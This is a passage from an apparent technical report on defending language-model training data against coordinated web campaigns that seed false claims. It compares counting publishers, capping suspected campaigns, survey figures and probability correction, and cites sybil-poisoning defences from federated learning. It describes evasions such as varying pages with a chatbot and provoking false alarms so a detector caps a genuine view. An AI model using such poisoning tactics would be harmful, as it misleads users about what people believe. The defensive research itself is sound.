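Counting pages inflates the seeder's number, so a developer could count independent publishers instead. If every genuine page in the example has a different publisher, A has 90,000 publishers, B has 10,000 and S has one. Using these numbers as effective counts would keep the nine-to-one ratio between the genuine views and almost eliminate the seeder's influence.

Real web pages rarely identify their authors reliably, so a developer would probably count domains. Suppose 5,000 pages for each view are on one large forum and the rest are on separate websites, while the seeder spreads its 20,000 pages over 200 domains. The counts would be 85,001 for A, 5,001 for B and 200 for S. The seeder has 0.2% of the total, but B's share of the genuine text has fallen from 10% to 5.6%, because half of its supporters count as a single publisher. Counting forum accounts separately would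 restore those supporters to the count, but accounts are easier to create than domains.

Counting domains also fails to measure independence if the seeder publishes on other people's websites. In the comment campaigns that Graf and colleagues simulated, every comment would count towards the site that hosts it, so comments on 20,000 websites would look like 20,000 independent publishers. News agencies cause a milder form of this error, because hundreds of newspapers may print one reporter's story. The domain count that Nijkamp and colleagues store for each document would have this weakness if a developer used it to measure independence.

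A similar problem arises in *federated learning*, where many participants train a shared model by computing parameter changes on their own data and submitting only those changes. One attacker can join under many false identities, called sybils. *Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (2018) introduced FoolsGold, a defence that compares participants' contributions by cosine similarity and gives less weight to those that closely resemble others. It worked even when sybils outnumbered honest participants, and it doesn't require an estimate of their number. In tests, it did better than earlier defences against attackers who mixed in honest data, added noise or held back some of their harmful changes.

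*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) notes that this approach assumes sybils' contributions are much more alike than honest ones. Since the weights depend on resemblance, we would expect honest participants with very similar data to lose influence along with the sybils, while a participant with unusual data keeps its full weight. On the web, the 10,000 authors who all tell the same story in favour of B would lose influence, but a seeder whose chatbot varied every page might not.

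FoolsGold is therefore a closer precedent for down-weighting similar text, whose weakness to variety it shares, than for counting publishers. It uses the contributions themselves to determine which participants are independent, whereas counting publishers requires outside evidence about who controls a website. It also compares every pair of participants, which would mean about 7.2 billion comparisons for the 120,000 pages in the example. A web corpus of several billion documents would need a method that takes less computation.

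### Capping only suspected campaigns

A developer could cap only the clusters that look coordinated and leave most others alone. Signs of coordination might include bursts of publication, shared hosting or accounts that always post together. This keeps the counts for popular views, but how well it works depends on how often the developer misjudges which clusters are coordinated.

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 genuine large clusters and 10 seeded ones, and a detector catches 80% of the seeded clusters and wrongly flags 2% of the genuine ones. These rates are assumed for illustration. The detector flags eight seeded clusters and 20 genuine ones, so 71% of the clusters the developer caps are genuine. For at least half of the flagged clusters to be seeded, the detector could wrongly flag no more than 0.8% of the genuine ones.

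The selective cap still does far less damage overall than a uniform one. If every cluster has 20,000 pages and K is 1,000, the corpus starts with 20 million genuine pages and 200,000 seeded ones.

| Rule | Genuine pages removed | Seeded pages left |
|---|---|---|
| No cap | 0 | 200,000 |
| Cap only flagged clusters | 380,000 | 48,000 |
| Cap every cluster | 19,000,000 | 10,000 |

The selective cap removes 76% of the seeded text and less than 2% of the genuine text, while the uniform cap removes 95% of both. But nearly all of the seeded text left under the selective cap is in the two clusters the detector missed, and those seeders keep their full influence.

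The totals also don't show how a false alarm affects a single question. This table applies a cap of 1,000 to different clusters in the three-claim example.

| Clusters that the detector flags | Shares of A / B / S |
|---|---|
| None | 75.0% / 8.3% / 16.7% |
| S | 89.1% / 9.9% / 1.0% |
| B | 81.1% / 0.9% / 18.0% |
| A and S | 8.3% / 83.3% / 8.3% |
| A | 3.2% / 32.3% / 64.5% |

When the detector flags only S, the result is close to the true balance between A and B. When it also flags A, B gets 83.3% of the text even though it is the minority view. A selective cap can therefore turn a majority into a small minority, while a uniform cap can reduce it to a tie.

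Seeders could provoke such mistakes on purpose. Someone promoting S could publish a few thousand obviously coordinated pages in favour of A and wait for the detector to flag A's whole cluster. If the detector missed S, S's share of the text would rise from a sixth to almost two-thirds. The developer could guard against this by capping only the pages that appear coordinated, but that requires evidence about individual pages, which is harder to get than evidence about a cluster.

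The false alarms are also unlikely to be random. Charities, churches and trade unions organise their supporters openly, and members who publish similar pages in the same week may all believe what they write. Views held mainly within organised groups would therefore lose more of their text than equally common views that people come to separately.

### Supplying survey figures

Page counts and publisher counts are indirect measures of what people believe, whereas survey reports give the share of people who hold a view. A developer could add survey reports to the training text, or have the model look them up when a user asks how common a view is.

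One report per survey would probably not be enough for training, since the models of Allen-Zhu and Li needed around 1,000 exposures to reach full capacity. But 1,000 documents of 300 tokens on each of 10,000 survey questions would total only 3 billion tokens, or 0.3% of a trillion-token corpus. The developer would be using a seeder's technique on its own model, and the documents on each question would form a narrative cluster, so any cap below 1,000 would have to exempt them.

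A model trained on a 2024 survey might also repeat its results years later as current opinion, so each document should give the date, the country and the exact question. The developer can reduce the risk of fabricated polls by taking results directly from known polling organisations rather than from pages that claim to report them. Neither precaution helps with the many questions that no pollster has asked.

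Retrieval avoids the problem of figures going out of date. A retrieval system searches a collection of documents when the user asks a question and adds the results to the model's prompt, so the model doesn't need to have memorised the figure. The study of climate opinion supports this approach, since Claude's estimates improved when the prompt included a related survey result.

The search should cover surveys, because searching ordinary pages repeats the original problem in a smaller sample. If a search returned five random pages from the 120,000 in the example, it would include at least one page for S about 60% of the time and miss B about 65% of the time. Real search engines rank their results, so a seeder who wrote pages to rank highly could get them into the results even more often.

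Models may also misjudge search results. *The SMeL Test* (2025) measures how models treat information from more and less trustworthy sources in their prompts. The models' implied ranking of sources was close to the researchers' own, but the paper still describes their judgement as a shortcoming that matters more as models rely on outside tools. It suggests training on labelled sources as a possible remedy.

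Attaching the count to a retrieved page as a bare number may achieve little. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reversed the confidence scores attached to retrieved information, so that high scores became low ones, and found no change in accuracy over 3,000 questions. Stating the period in which a fact was true did improve the answers. A full sentence, such as "In a 2026 survey, 62% of adults agreed", may therefore work better than a bare number.

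Survey figures mainly help with questions about public opinion. If a user asks whether A is true, the answer will still reflect the weighted text, which includes the seeder's pages at whatever weight the rule gives them.

### Correcting probabilities after training

A developer who knows how a rule changed the weights can use the corrections for undersampling to convert the model's probabilities back into the original page shares. The form of the rule determines whether a developer can undo it without a record of the weights.

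The weights in *SoftDedup*, which He and colleagues make proportional to (1/p)^T, show how narrow the margin can be. As an idealisation, suppose the commonness p were exactly the share of pages that make a claim. The claim's total weight would then be

p · (1/p)^T = p^(1 − T)

For T between 0 and 1, this is the power rule with α = 1 − T, which a developer can reverse. At T = 1, the simplest version of the formula, every claim ends up with the same total, so the model's probabilities no longer reflect the page counts. In practice, p measures how predictable the wording is, so even versions with T below 1 would be only roughly reversible. Storing a weight for each document avoids this problem.

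Undoing all the weights would also restore the seeder's original share, but a developer can choose which weights to undo. After a cap of 1,000, a model that matches its text gives A, B and S a third each. Multiplying A's share by 90 and B's by 10, and leaving S's alone, gives 89.1%, 9.9% and 1.0% after rescaling. A detector that flagged only S before training would have produced the same shares. The developer can therefore wait until a campaign is discovered, and can reverse a false alarm without training a new model.

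The correction works only when someone applies it to a list of possible answers. This suits a developer who wants to estimate page shares from a base model, but it doesn't change what an assistant writes in an ordinary conversation. The correction also can't recover a fact or an argument that appeared only on the deleted pages.

### Comparing the remedies

The table compares each remedy with a uniform cap of 1,000. "Measured" means an experiment has tested something close to the effect, and "inferred" means the entry follows from the mechanism or the examples above.

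| Remedy | Seeder's dose | Prevalence knowledge | Factual recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store cluster sizes | No change (inferred) | No change until someone uses the sizes (inferred) | No change (inferred) |
| Put counts or sources in the text | No change, but a count label advertises the seeder's total (inferred) | Could restore page shares, including the seeder's (inferred) | Better with source labels (measured on artificial biographies) |
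| Count publishers | Much lower if the seeder controls few identifiable sites (inferred; measured only for similar contributions in federated learning) | Keeps the balance between independent publishers, but undercounts shared platforms (inferred) | Better for facts that many publishers report (inferred) |
| Cap only suspected clusters | Higher in total, because missed seeders keep their full dose (inferred from assumed error rates) | Kept for most popular views, badly distorted by false alarms (inferred) | Kept for most large clusters (inferred) |
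| Supply survey figures | No change (inferred) | Better with a related figure in the prompt (measured for climate opinion); probably better after training on reports (inferred) | No change for other facts (inferred) |
| Correct probabilities | No change in training; the developer chooses the seeder's share of the corrected answer (inferred) | Restores page shares for a fixed list of answers (inferred) | No change (inferred) |
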